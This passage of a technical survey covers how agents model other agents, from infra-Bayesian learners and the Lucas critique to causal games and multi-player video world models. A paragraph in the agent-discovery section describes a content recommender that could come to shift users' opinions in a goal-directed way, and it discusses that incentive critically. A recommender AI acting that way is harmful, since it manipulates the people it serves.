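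Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case where a learner can achieve regret of about √T with computation that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The agent's options and the outcomes are points in two balls, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the option to the average outcome. The learner uses an ellipsoid to represent the combinations of option and outcome it has seen. In the simplest version, it picks the option with the best worst-case reward among the outcomes inside the ellipsoid, repeats it for a while, and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome falls outside. The number of enlargements grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so the learner's expectations are about right most of the time. This version has regret of about T^(2/3). Ending the repetitions as soon as the results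 look surprising reduces it to about √T.

Small changes to this case make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. This is a serious limitation for games, because the possible probabilities of another player's actions form a simplex. If the agent has only a short list of options, however, it can use an ordinary regret minimiser. It will then do nearly as well as the best option on the list, so it will earn at least close to the highest amount that any option guarantees.

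### A small infra-Bayesian agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. In one experiment it chooses between two options. The first gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process picks new probabilities in every round. The agent always takes the second, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first had given the reward more often in the past, since an adversary might have arranged this to draw it to the first option. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would lead to the same choice.

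Their second experiment shows a drawback of this caution. One option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the first option occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
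| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does better than the Bayesian agent in risky worlds only if the Bayesian's prior is badly wrong. In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 corresponds to taking the worse option 99 times in a safe world. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that its regret also grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

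The agent can also handle an opponent who predicts its policy. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains 1. A predictor has put 10 in the closed box if it expected the player to leave the open one, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α. The agent correctly takes only the closed box when α is above 0.55, because its hypothesis makes the contents depend on its policy. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tests only how it chooses.

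### Several such agents haggling

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post that develops an idea of Kosoy's, considers several of these agents in a repeated game. Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the others. A hypothesis specifies what can happen but not how likely it is. The agent picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed payoff among those its experience hasn't refuted, acts on it until something contradicts it, and then picks again. The list always includes "anything can happen", so the agent never runs out of hypotheses. If any hypothesis on the list is true, an agent that is patient enough eventually earns at least what that hypothesis guarantees.

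In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent starts with the most attractive hypothesis, that the other will keep cooperating while it defects. Both are wrong, so they move on to less favourable hypotheses in which they cooperate some of the time. If they lower their demands at a similar rate, they may reach steady cooperation, which earns each of them 2 per round. If one lowers its demands sooner, it might always cooperate while the other defects in a quarter of the rounds. It then averages 1.5 per round and the other averages 2.25.

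The post conjectures, with only an informal argument, that two players always end up in one of two situations. Either the outcome is close to Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing, or one player earns only what it could secure against any opponent and the other best-responds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second situation is mutual defection. Players with more than one possible way to cooperate must synchronize their cycles of moves. The advantage over reflective oracles is that the agents may have different priors and don't need to share anything.

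The method requires that an agent can recover from testing any of its hypotheses, which excludes opponents that play grim trigger. If the agent starts by defecting to see how such an opponent responds, the opponent will defect in every later round, and the agent will never again earn more than 1 a round.

### What caution gives up

A player's maximin payoff in a two-player game is the best payoff it can guarantee against every possible opponent. *fixed points in mortal population games* points out that achieving it wouldn't be very interesting, because the player needs to know only its own rewards and nothing about the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, that payoff is 1, and a player guarantees it by defecting.

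To do better, an agent needs a true hypothesis that rules out enough bad behaviour. Suppose it believes that whenever it cooperates, the other player will cooperate in the next round with probability at least q, and that after it defects, anything may happen. Always cooperating then guarantees a long-run average payoff of 2q, and always defecting guarantees 1. Alternating guarantees 0.5 + q, which is never more than the larger of those two. The agent therefore cooperates if q is above 1/2.

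If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, the hypothesis with q = 0.4 is true, because tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation. But an agent with only this hypothesis defects. Tit-for-tat defects in reply, which is also consistent with the hypothesis, so the agent has no reason to change. If the agent also has the hypothesis with q = 1, and tries the most promising hypothesis first, it will cooperate and earn 2 a round. The agent can therefore be optimistic about which hypothesis is true while staying cautious about what each hypothesis leaves open.

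This makes choosing hypotheses easier than it is for a Bayesian, who needs a complete description of the opponent, but the guarantee is only as good as the best true hypothesis on the list. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which appeared before the regret bounds of 2025 and 2026, called the general guarantees provable at the time "pretty weak". The newer bounds show that an agent can approach its guaranteed payoff faster, and sometimes with little computation. They don't raise that payoff, so an agent whose best true hypothesis has q = 0.4 can meet its guarantee while earning half of what it could have earned against tit-for-tat.

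## Causal diagrams in which policies respond to incentives

The cautious hypotheses of the last section limit what another agent might do but don't describe its reasons, which matter when circumstances change. By the early 1970s, economists were fitting equations to past data on spending, investment and prices, then using them to simulate policies that no government had tried. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that these simulations contain no useful information about what the policies would do, even if the equations forecast well from one quarter to the next. The equations summarise people's decision rules, and people choose those rules to suit the circumstances they expect. A new policy changes the circumstances, so it changes the rules. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

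### One equation and two payments

In one of Lucas's examples, a consumer spends a fixed share k of his permanent income, which is the steady income that would be worth as much to him as the income he expects. Suppose his income has always fluctuated in such a way that his best forecast is a weighted average of past incomes, with more weight on recent ones. An economist who watches him for long enough can then fit the equation

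c_t = k(1 − β) · y_t + kβ(1 − φ) · Σ_j φʲ · y_{t−j}

where c is his spending, y is his income, β is his discount factor and φ determines how slowly the weights fade.

If k = 0.9, β = 0.95 and φ = 0.6, and the government pays him an extra 100, the equation predicts that he will spend 38.7 more in that period. But if the government has announced that it will repeat the payment every period, his permanent income rises by 100 and he spends 90 more at once. If it has announced a single payment, his permanent income rises by only 5 and he spends 4.5 more. The equation predicts 38.7 in both cases because it has no input for what he knows about the future.

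For the permanent payment, the error shrinks as the new income enters the average. Lucas shows that the error never disappears for other policies, such as a payment that grows steadily.

The errors can be large. Earlier work on investment had treated every tax credit as permanent. A firm that expects a credit to end soon has an extra reason to invest now, so a temporary credit can have a larger immediate effect. Assuming a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, Lucas calculated that a credit lasting one year on average, after an average of five years without one, would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit method predicts.

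Lucas's remedy is to estimate how the parameters of people's behaviour depend on the government's own rule, instead of treating them as constants. In the terms used earlier, this replaces a fixed map from histories to actions with a decision rule. This method works only if people know the government's rule. If the government improvises, nobody can predict how people will interpret what it does, so Lucas concludes that policymakers who want to predict the public's response have to tell the public what rule they are following.

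### Graphs with a node for each decision rule

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it, so the probability of a complete set of values is the product

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π_i P(v_i | parents of v_i)

To predict what happens if someone sets a variable from outside, we delete the arrows into it, fix its value and assume every other factor stays the same. This assumption is reasonable for physical mechanisms. For example, heating a room with a fire doesn't change the law that relates temperature to the reading on a thermometer. The assumption fails for Lucas's consumer, because a change in how the government sets his income also changes how his spending depends on his income.

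An influence diagram adds decision nodes and utility nodes to the graph. A decision node has no distribution until an agent chooses one, and the arrows into it show what the agent knows when it decides. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended these diagrams to several agents in 2003, as a compact way to represent and solve games. They also gave a test, based only on the graph, for whether one decision rule matters to the choice of another.

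Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, turn these diagrams into causal models. In a causal game, the arrows must show real causal influence, so that the graph correctly predicts the effects of interventions whatever policies the players choose. A structural causal game also makes every variable a deterministic function of its parents and random noise, which is necessary for answering questions about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

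They then give every variable a second kind of parent, a mechanism node, which determines how the variable depends on its other parents. For a decision, the mechanism node is the agent's decision rule. For a payoff, it is the table of payoffs. Arrows between mechanism nodes show what each decision rule responds to. In matching pennies, the mechanism nodes form this graph:

his payoffs → his rule ⇄ her rule ← her payoffs

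No arrow runs directly from her payoffs to his rule, because he doesn't need to know her payoffs once he knows how she will play. The two rules depend on each other, so the graph contains a cycle. Ordinary causal graphs don't allow cycles, because working out the values would never end. Hammond and colleagues instead specify which rules each agent might choose in response to the other mechanisms, and look for combinations in which every agent's rule is one it might choose. If each agent plays a best response and makes only one decision, these combinations are the Nash equilibria. Agents can also be modelled in other ways, for example as accepting any rule whose payoff is within epsilon of the best.

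### The same bonus before and after

Hammond and colleagues distinguish between interventions that the players know about when they choose their policies and those that they don't. Suppose the mismatcher again gets a bonus of 0.5 whenever she shows heads. If neither player knows about the bonus, both keep tossing fair coins, and she collects it half the time. If both know, they play the equilibrium of the new game. The table also shows what happens if she can respond but his rule stays fixed.

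| | He shows heads | She shows heads | His payoff | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bonus after both have set their policies | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Bonus that only she can respond to | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bonus before either has set a policy | 75% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In the last row, she gets the bonus, but only his behaviour changes. With the bonus, she will randomise only if he shows heads 75% of the time, and he will still randomise only if she shows each side half the time. A model that held his behaviour fixed would predict that she always shows heads. Tables of their past moves would give the right frequency for her, though for the wrong reason, and the wrong frequency for him.

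Her payoffs can affect his rule only through hers, yet his rule changes even though hers is the same in the first and last rows. This couldn't happen in a graph without cycles, where an influence can't pass through a node that doesn't change. It happens here because the two rules have to be consistent with each other, and after the bonus, her old rule is consistent only with a new rule for him.

Matching pennies has one equilibrium, so each question about it has one answer, but Hammond and colleagues' main example has several equilibria. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. Going to university lowers the worker's payoff by 1 if hard-working and 2 if lazy, and getting a job raises it by 5. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker, but it sees only whether the worker has a degree. In some equilibria nobody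 goes to university, in others everybody goes, and in one only half of the hard workers go.

Now a lottery sends half of all workers to university. If the firm knows about the lottery, it learns nothing about a worker from a degree. Its best response is to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. If the firm doesn't know, it keeps its old rule, and the worker's expected payoff can be anywhere from 1.75 to 4.25, depending on which equilibrium the worker and firm were in before the lottery and how the firm would have treated the kind of applicant it never used to see.

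(Simply observing that a worker went to university is different again, because in the third kind of equilibrium it shows that they are hard-working. The disagreement about the twins was over whether an agent should treat its own action as an observation or an intervention.)

A causal game gives a separate answer for each equilibrium and has no method for choosing among them. This doesn't matter if the question is whether an intervention would help in every equilibrium. But the modeller has to know the payoffs and how the agents choose, and has to assume that the agents also know the game's parameters. An interactive POMDP lets players be uncertain about each other's payoffs, but the modeller has to cut off their nested beliefs about each other's beliefs at some finite depth.

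### Finding the agents by experiment

In these examples, the modeller decided in advance which nodes were decisions and which were payoffs. Kenton and colleagues use mechanism nodes to identify decisions and payoffs from experiments. Their criterion is that an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, and they apply it by testing for certain arrows between mechanisms.

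In one example, a mouse stands between two squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%, so the mouse goes right. If someone usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will go left. It will also change direction if the ice gets so slippery that it usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

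The experimenter therefore needs two kinds of intervention. To change a mechanism, the experimenter alters the ice or the cheese in every trial, so that the mouse can adapt. To change only an outcome, the experimenter intervenes in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning. The procedure then has three steps:

1. For each pair of nodes, including mechanism nodes, hold all the others fixed, vary the first and see whether the second changes. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
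2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, run two more tests. See whether the second mechanism still responds when the first one's variable no longer affects anything else. Then see whether it stops responding when its own variable no longer affects anything. If both are true, mark the arrow.
3. A variable whose mechanism has a marked arrow into it is a decision, and one whose mechanism has a marked arrow out of it is a utility. Decisions and utilities that marked arrows connect belong to one agent.

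The mouse's rule responds to where the cheese usually is. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so the first test of step 2 has nothing to cut off, and the response remains. The mouse would have no reason to respond if its choice no longer affected its position. The experimenter therefore marks the arrow for this response. The mouse also responds to the ice, but it would stop if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. The experimenter leaves that arrow unmarked because the mouse values its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

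Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The strongest are that every agent plays a best response in every situation, whatever the experimenter has changed, and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way. The first step alone could take 6 × 2⁵ = 192 experiments for the mouse's diagram, which has only three variables and three mechanisms, even if each had just two settings. The mouse would have to relearn its task in many of these experiments. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist.

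Whether something counts as an agent also depends on what the modeller includes. A thermostat alone is not an agent, but a thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. A reinforcement learning process is an agent, but the policy it produces usually isn't once training has ended. A fixed mapping from inputs to outputs is therefore an adequate model of a frozen network as long as nobody retrains it. A modeller who expects retraining has to include the people and the process that do it.

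Leaving out that process can hide an incentive. An earlier proposal would train a content recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the recommender would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people started to react differently to recommendations, the fitted model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By their criterion, the recommender may then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, even though the ordinary influence diagram looks safe.

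The procedure makes mistakes when its assumptions fail, and two of these mistakes involve several agents. If a person and a robot have the same utility, it treats them as one agent. If player A's choice affects only B's payoff while B's choice affects both payoffs, it recognises B's decision but classifies A's choice as a chance event. A's choice of rule can benefit A only through B's response to it, and the assumptions exclude agents that plan this way. But a player in a program game plans this way when it submits a program that rewards cooperation. The procedure can therefore miss an agent that affects its own payoff only through others' models of it.

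*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. Essentially the same model of the mouse can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, but the procedure finds an agent only when they are included. The paper also prefers a continuous measure to a verdict of agent or non-agent, and considers the procedure too theoretical to apply. Kenton and colleagues accept part of the first point, since they say that classifying variables is only meaningful relative to the modeller's choice of variables. This seems acceptable for a modeller who wants to check a description they have already chosen, but it means the procedure can't settle disputes about which description to use.

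### Recovering a world model from a policy

Using a decision rule to predict an agent also requires knowing the agent's world model. Richens and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the agent's behaviour reveals this model. They consider agents that take a goal as an additional input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve every goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

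The method is to offer the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, it might have to repeat an action 100 times, and commit at the start either to at most 30 successes or to more than 30. A competent agent picks the likelier option. By changing the threshold and noting where the agent switches, the experimenter can estimate the probability of success without ever seeing the environment. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most

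√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 for goals with 100 sub-goals and 0.0075 for goals with 10,000. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For an event with probability 0.001 and goals with 100 sub-goals, the bound is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about the event. An agent that is only good at achieving immediate outcomes need not have a world model at all. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

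Many goals are necessary because an agent's behaviour under a single goal reveals little about its beliefs. Suppose the mouse believes that the cheese is on the right with probability q, and we don't know q. If it goes right, we learn only that q is above 0.5. Now add a reward of 0.2 for choosing left, on the same scale as the cheese. The mouse will go left if q is below 0.7 and right if it is above, so we can't predict its choice from having seen it go right before. If the reward is 0.6, it will go left whatever q is. If we could offer rewards of many sizes, we could infer q from the size at which it switched to the left.

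*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem in general. It assumes that a world model guides the agent's behaviour, and derives bounds on what the agent may do in environments where nobody has observed it. The paper presents these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone. As with the mouse, an observer can sometimes rule out certain actions without being able to predict which one the agent will take. To predict more precisely, the observer would need other evidence, such as access to the agent's internal workings.

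### When the environment adapts too

The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't cover the agents that are hardest to model. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully and can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. A tit-for-tat player fits these assumptions if the state includes both players' last actions. A grim-trigger player does not, because nothing the first agent does can restore cooperation after a defection. Nor does a learner that keeps a count of everything it has seen, because the count never returns to an earlier value. Leaving the count out of the state wouldn't help, because the transition probabilities would then drift as the learner changed its behaviour.

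Judging by its title, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends earlier work to environments that the agent sees only in part. This matters when other agents are present, because their memories and beliefs are usually hidden. But a hidden state that follows fixed laws is still easier to model than an opponent who keeps changing in response to the agent.

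Even where the theorem applies, the recovered model describes the personal environment, whose dynamics already include the other agents' policies. Such a model has the same weakness as the equations Lucas criticised. Suppose an observer recovers the mismatcher's world model before anyone has mentioned the bonus. The model correctly includes the fact that the matcher shows heads half the time, but not that he does so because of how she plays. The observer then adds the bonus to her payoffs, works out her best response and predicts that she will always show heads. But if the matcher has also heard about the bonus, she will still show heads half the time, and he will show heads 75% of the time.

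## Learned world models with several players

A neural network trained on recordings of past play usually captures only how the other agents have acted so far, as does a world model recovered from an agent's behaviour. How much this matters depends on which actions the network receives as inputs and which it has to predict.

The formula for the personal environment helps to compare the designs in use:

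ν₁(e | h, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | h) · σ(e | h, a, b)

| What the network learns | Whose actions it receives | Where the other players' choices come from |
|---|---|---|
| ν₁, the personal environment | One player's | The network absorbs them into its forecast |
| σ, the shared environment | Every player's | Somebody has to supply them |
| π₂, the other player's policy | None, only what one player has observed | The network predicts them |

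### Predicting the next frame

A single frame of video can contain over 400,000 numbers, so most systems compress it first. An encoder turns each frame into a much smaller array of numbers, called its latent state, and a decoder turns latent states back into frames. Another network learns to predict the next latent state from the earlier ones and the action. To generate a video, the system adds each prediction to the history and predicts again. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of this kind that turns one picture into a playable 3D scene.

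The past rarely determines the next frame completely. If a car is equally likely to swerve left or right, a network trained to make one best guess predicts a blurred average of the two. Diffusion models avoid this by turning random noise into one of the possible frames. Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, use a version called flow matching to model Rocket League, a game in which cars play football. During training, they mix the true next latent state, z₁, with random noise, z₀:

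z_τ = τ · z₁ + (1 − τ) · z₀

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture, τ, the earlier latent states and the actions, and learns to predict z₁ − z₀, the direction from the noise to the true state. To generate a new state, it starts from pure noise and follows the predicted directions in a few steps. Some noise leads to a swerve to the left and some to a swerve to the right. So if the inputs leave out a player's actions, the noise has to decide what that player does.

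When the network generates video, it builds on its own imperfect frames, so small errors can accumulate. Hu and colleagues therefore add a different amount of noise to each training frame, including the past ones, so that the network learns to work from imperfect inputs. They measure quality partly by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real frames (lower is better). Four seconds into a generated video, the FID was 10.7 with this method and 32.5 for a network trained on clean past frames.

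### Other agents as part of the dynamics

Genie 2 takes the keyboard and mouse actions of one player, so it has to predict everyone else in the scene as part of the environment. Parker-Holder and colleagues list predicting other agents' behaviour among the abilities that emerged from training on a large collection of videos. Their evidence is a set of short clips with computer-controlled characters.

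Google DeepMind has been more cautious about the later models. In August 2025 it listed interactions between several independent agents among the limitations of Genie 3. It advertises its 2026 model, Genie 4, as having characters that behave naturally and can talk to the user and to each other. But it also calls accurate modelling of complex interactions between users, several independent agents and their shared environment "an ongoing research challenge".

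These claims are compatible because a character can look natural even if its behaviour doesn't accurately forecast anyone's. If a pedestrian in a generated street turns left, a viewer can't tell whether real pedestrians in that position would turn left 90% of the time or 10%.

Errors are easier to see in Rocket League because the model's output can be compared with a real game. Hu and colleagues also trained models that receive only one player's view and actions, and so must predict what the other three cars are doing. A car that stays out of view for longer than the model's short memory has often disappeared when the camera turns back. Sometimes a car merges into the ball and never reappears.

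Leaving out the other players could also cause a less visible error. The bots that produced the training data see the game's full state, including cars outside the camera's view. Suppose a bot usually brakes when a car is about to cut in from behind. A network that sees only the bot's view can learn that braking is evidence of such a car. When a person brakes for no reason, the network may make a car appear. The model that learned from doctors' records made the same mistake. If the network receives every player's view and actions, less of the information behind each action is hidden from it.

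### Every player's actions as inputs

The main model that Hu and colleagues built gives a probability distribution over the next latent states of all four players' views, given the past views and everybody's actions:

p(z¹⁻⁴ at t + 1 | z¹⁻⁴ up to t, a¹⁻⁴ up to t)

This is a learned version of σ. The training data come from 82,983 matches between teams of two, about 10,000 hours of play. A separate copy of Nexto, a bot that had learned by playing against itself, drove each car.

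The network arranges the four views in one grid, so it can relate any part of one view to any part of another. It receives the players' key presses in the same order as their views, but it has to learn which key presses affect which view. The largest version has 5 billion parameters and generates all four views at 20 frames per second on one Nvidia B200 graphics processor. Image quality held steady for five minutes, the longest period measured, although the model's memory covers only the last 20 latent states, or two seconds of play.

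Generated video can look realistic without following the players' commands, so Hu and colleagues trained a classifier to detect, from eight frames of video, which of nine keys a player is pressing. They divide its score on generated video by its score on real video that has passed through the encoder and decoder. A ratio of 1 means that the commanded actions are equally visible in both. A one-player version of the model scored 0.91, and across several models the ratio correlated closely with human judgements (0.84). Image quality stopped improving once the model had about 50 hours of distinct training data, but the ratio kept rising with more, so judging by image quality alone would have led a developer to stop collecting data too early.

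This ratio was measured on one-player versions, so it doesn't show whether the four-player model attributes each action to the right car. The evidence for the four-player model is mainly image quality, examples in which the views agree, and a test of how well a linear readout can recover the ball's position from the network's internal state. The readout's error fell from 2,130 to 1,448 game units as the network grew from 100 million to 5 billion parameters.

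Hu and colleagues conclude that four-player models clearly outperform one-player models because the additional views and actions leave less to guess. But in one of their comparisons, with the same training budget, a one-player model produced better images of a single view, and a four-player model trained from scratch failed badly. Training on single views first made up most of the difference. The four-player model's advantage is easier to see in interactions. It largely avoids losing cars that go off-screen, and Hu and colleagues did not observe cars merging into the ball.

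### From two players to four

*Gamma-World* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) also gives a network every player's actions, but the network is meant to work for different numbers of players. The data come from Minecraft, where scripted bots move, mine, fight and build together. Each player's action at each frame has 25 components, of which 23 are discrete controls and two describe camera movement.

The network has to tell the players apart, although their numbering is arbitrary. If the players are labelled with the positions 1 to 4 on a line, players 1 and 4 are further apart than players 1 and 2, and the network may treat those pairs differently. Liu and colleagues place the labels at the corners of a regular simplex (a tetrahedron for four players), so that every pair is equally far apart. With V labels of length 1, the squared distance between any two is 2V/(V − 1), or 8/3 for four players.

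Gamma-World also reduces the computation needed to keep the players' views consistent. If the network compares every part of each view with every part of all the others, the computation grows with the square of the number of players. In Gamma-World, the views exchange information only through a small shared memory with eight slots for each latent frame, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of players. Going from two players to eight therefore multiplies it by about 4 instead of 16.

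The table compares Gamma-World with Solaris, another multiplayer Minecraft model. It uses the Fréchet video distance, which is similar to FID but applies to short clips.

| Test | Solaris | Gamma-World |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 333.8 | 184.1 |
| Grounding | 301.9 | 199.3 |
| Movement | 311.1 | 191.5 |
| Building | 448.6 | 264.5 |
| Consistency between views | 443.1 | 280.0 |

In a separate comparison of designs, replacing learned player labels with the simplex lowered the distance from 256.3 to 228.5. Adding the shared memory lowered it only slightly more, to 223.4, so the memory mostly improves speed.

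Liu and colleagues used a model trained only on two-player recordings to generate four players' views. Each training step used two of the four player labels, chosen at random, so training covered all four. In their example videos, the four views stay synchronised. This suggests that the model can handle extra players, but the examples don't establish how much quality it loses.

The task is also easier than it may sound, because the model receives all four players' actions and only has to predict their effects. Digging up a block has the same effect however many people are playing, though a player's decision to dig may well depend on who else is there. For example, two of four players can team up against a third, which never happens in two-player recordings. Going from two players to four therefore tests whether the model has learned the rules of the world, but not whether it can predict how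 people would behave in the larger group.

In matching pennies, a network that receives both players' moves will still predict the winner correctly after the mismatcher gets a bonus for showing heads, but it will not predict that the matcher will show heads more often. Whoever plans with the network must therefore supply the other player's move probabilities. The advantage is that the network stays correct when the players change their policies, whereas a model that had learned those policies as part of the game would have to be retrained.

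### Cars that nobody controls

Hu and colleagues partly close this gap. During training, they sometimes replace a player's actions with a marker that means "absent". The network must then infer that player's actions from the scene, so it learns a policy for the missing player along with the dynamics. When a person plays alone in the trained model, it can control the other three cars, which move around and compete for the ball. Hu and colleagues describe this as emulating a theory of mind.

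That description is too generous, because the policy can imitate the bot, Nexto, without representing the bot's goals, just as a simple rule can pass the Sally-Anne false-belief test. The policy maps about two seconds of video to behaviour, and it was trained only on Nexto's behaviour. Hu and colleagues show examples of the uncontrolled cars but don't report how often the cars' moves match what Nexto would have done.

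Nexto was not learning while it generated the data, so a fixed map may be a good model of it. The map will become wrong if somebody retrains the bot. It may also be wrong about how human players would respond to each other.

Even cars that a person controls sometimes behave like the bots. In about 40 minutes of human play, Hu and colleagues counted roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps that the player had not commanded. Nexto starts almost every match by boosting towards the ball, and the model may do the same with the player's car when the player holds back. But if all the players leave their cars alone, the cars stay where they are, although the training data contain no such scene. The model seems to have learned that cars move only when someone drives them. It has not learned a similar rule for the ball, which tends to roll towards a goal if nobody touches it for a while.

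### Teammates who keep learning

Nexto's policy stayed the same throughout. Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025), in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study teammates that all learn at the same time. Their agents play the real game for a while, a shared world model learns from the recordings, and each agent then practises in futures the model generates.

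In these imagined futures, the world model receives only the practising agent's own action and treats the teammates' behaviour as part of the environment's dynamics, as Genie 2 does. A separate network, the teammate predictor, estimates the probabilities of each teammate's next action from what the practising agent has observed. It learns by comparing its estimates with the actions the teammates took. The practising agent uses these probabilities to choose its own action.

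However, the predicted actions don't feed back into the dynamics. The predictor could give a 90% chance that a teammate will attack, while the imagined next state shows the teammate retreating. Imagining all the agents together would avoid this conflict, but Deihim and colleagues object that it would need much more memory and might let agents rely on information they won't have in the real game.

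The system was tested on 12 battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where a team has to beat the game's built-in opponent. The agents had 50,000 steps of real experience in nine of the battles and 200,000 in the other three. Their average win rate was 61.1%, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier world model and 24.3% for the best method without one. The large lead over methods without a world model is convincing, but the 4-point lead over the earlier world model isn't, because there were only four runs per battle and the standard deviation was above 20 points in several battles.

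The effect of removing the teammate predictor depends on the task:

| Task | Full system | Without the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 soldiers a side (win rate) | 83% | 65% |
| StarCraft, 8 soldiers a side (win rate) | 65% | 0% |
| Pistonball, 20 agents (reward) | 92.6 | 90.3 |
| Cooperative Pong (reward) | 54.5 | 56.3 |

(In the paper's main results, the full system's win rate in the battle with eight soldiers is slightly different, at 67%.) The predictor was essential in that battle but slightly harmful in Cooperative Pong. Deihim and colleagues suggest that a Pong player needs to watch the ball and information about the other player is mostly a distraction. The number of agents alone doesn't explain these results, because the predictor made little difference in Pistonball, which has 20 agents.

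Each teammate also chooses its actions using predictions about the others. The predictor estimates a teammate's action directly, without simulating its reasoning, which avoids an endless regress. But its estimates describe the policies in the recordings, and the teammates' policies change with every round of practice.

Because the agents' policies change during training, the world model trains more often on recent recordings, with weights that shrink exponentially with age. When Deihim and colleagues removed this weighting, the win rate with eight soldiers fell from 65% to 52%. Even with the weighting, performance sometimes dips during training, and they suspect this happens because the world model temporarily lags behind the agents' policies.

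A simple predictor shows why some delay in adapting to a teammate's new behaviour is hard to avoid. Suppose it uses a weighted average of past moves to estimate how often a teammate goes left, and multiplies each past move's weight by 0.99 at every step. If the teammate switches from always going left to always going right, the predictor takes 69 steps to give right the higher probability. Multiplying by 0.9 reduces this to 7 steps, but the estimate then depends on so few moves that, for a steady teammate who goes left half the time, its typical error is 11 percentage points instead of 4. LOLA avoids this trade-off by predicting the other player's next learning step, but this requires information about how the other player learns.

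The tasks also make prediction easier because they are mostly cooperative. A teammate has no reason to mislead an agent whose success it shares, but an opponent might build a habit and then break it, as the mismatcher did. Deihim and colleagues leave competitive settings to future work.

### Using what the others really did

An agent that only wants to learn from a past decision may not need to predict the others at all, because it has already seen what they did. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, develop this idea into what they call a counterfactual world model. They write the next state as

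x′ = f(x, a, u)

where x is the current state, a is the agent's action and u stands for everything else that affects the outcome, including the other agents' choices. An ordinary world model knows x and a, so it has to predict the effects of u. A counterfactual world model also receives a transition that really happened. From this it works out what it can about u, and then predicts what a different action would have led to under the same circumstances.

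In the multi-agent experiment, each of K agents sees its own random whole number between −10 and 10 and picks a number from the same range. All agents receive the same reward, which is minus the sum of the squared differences between the number each agent saw and the number it picked. Each agent should pick the number it saw, but its reward also depends on the other agents' mistakes.

For example, suppose an agent sees 3 and picks 5, and the reward is −604. Its own mistake accounts for 4 of this, so the others must account for 600, and picking 3 would have given a reward of −600. The agent can work this out from one round with arithmetic, without a model of the others.

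An agent that instead simulates new rounds for each option has a much harder task. If nine other agents pick at random, their contribution has an average of 660 and a standard deviation of 260, which makes a difference of 4 between the two options very hard to detect. Even with a perfect model of the others, the agent would need to average more than 30,000 simulated rounds per option to make that difference twice as large as its standard error.

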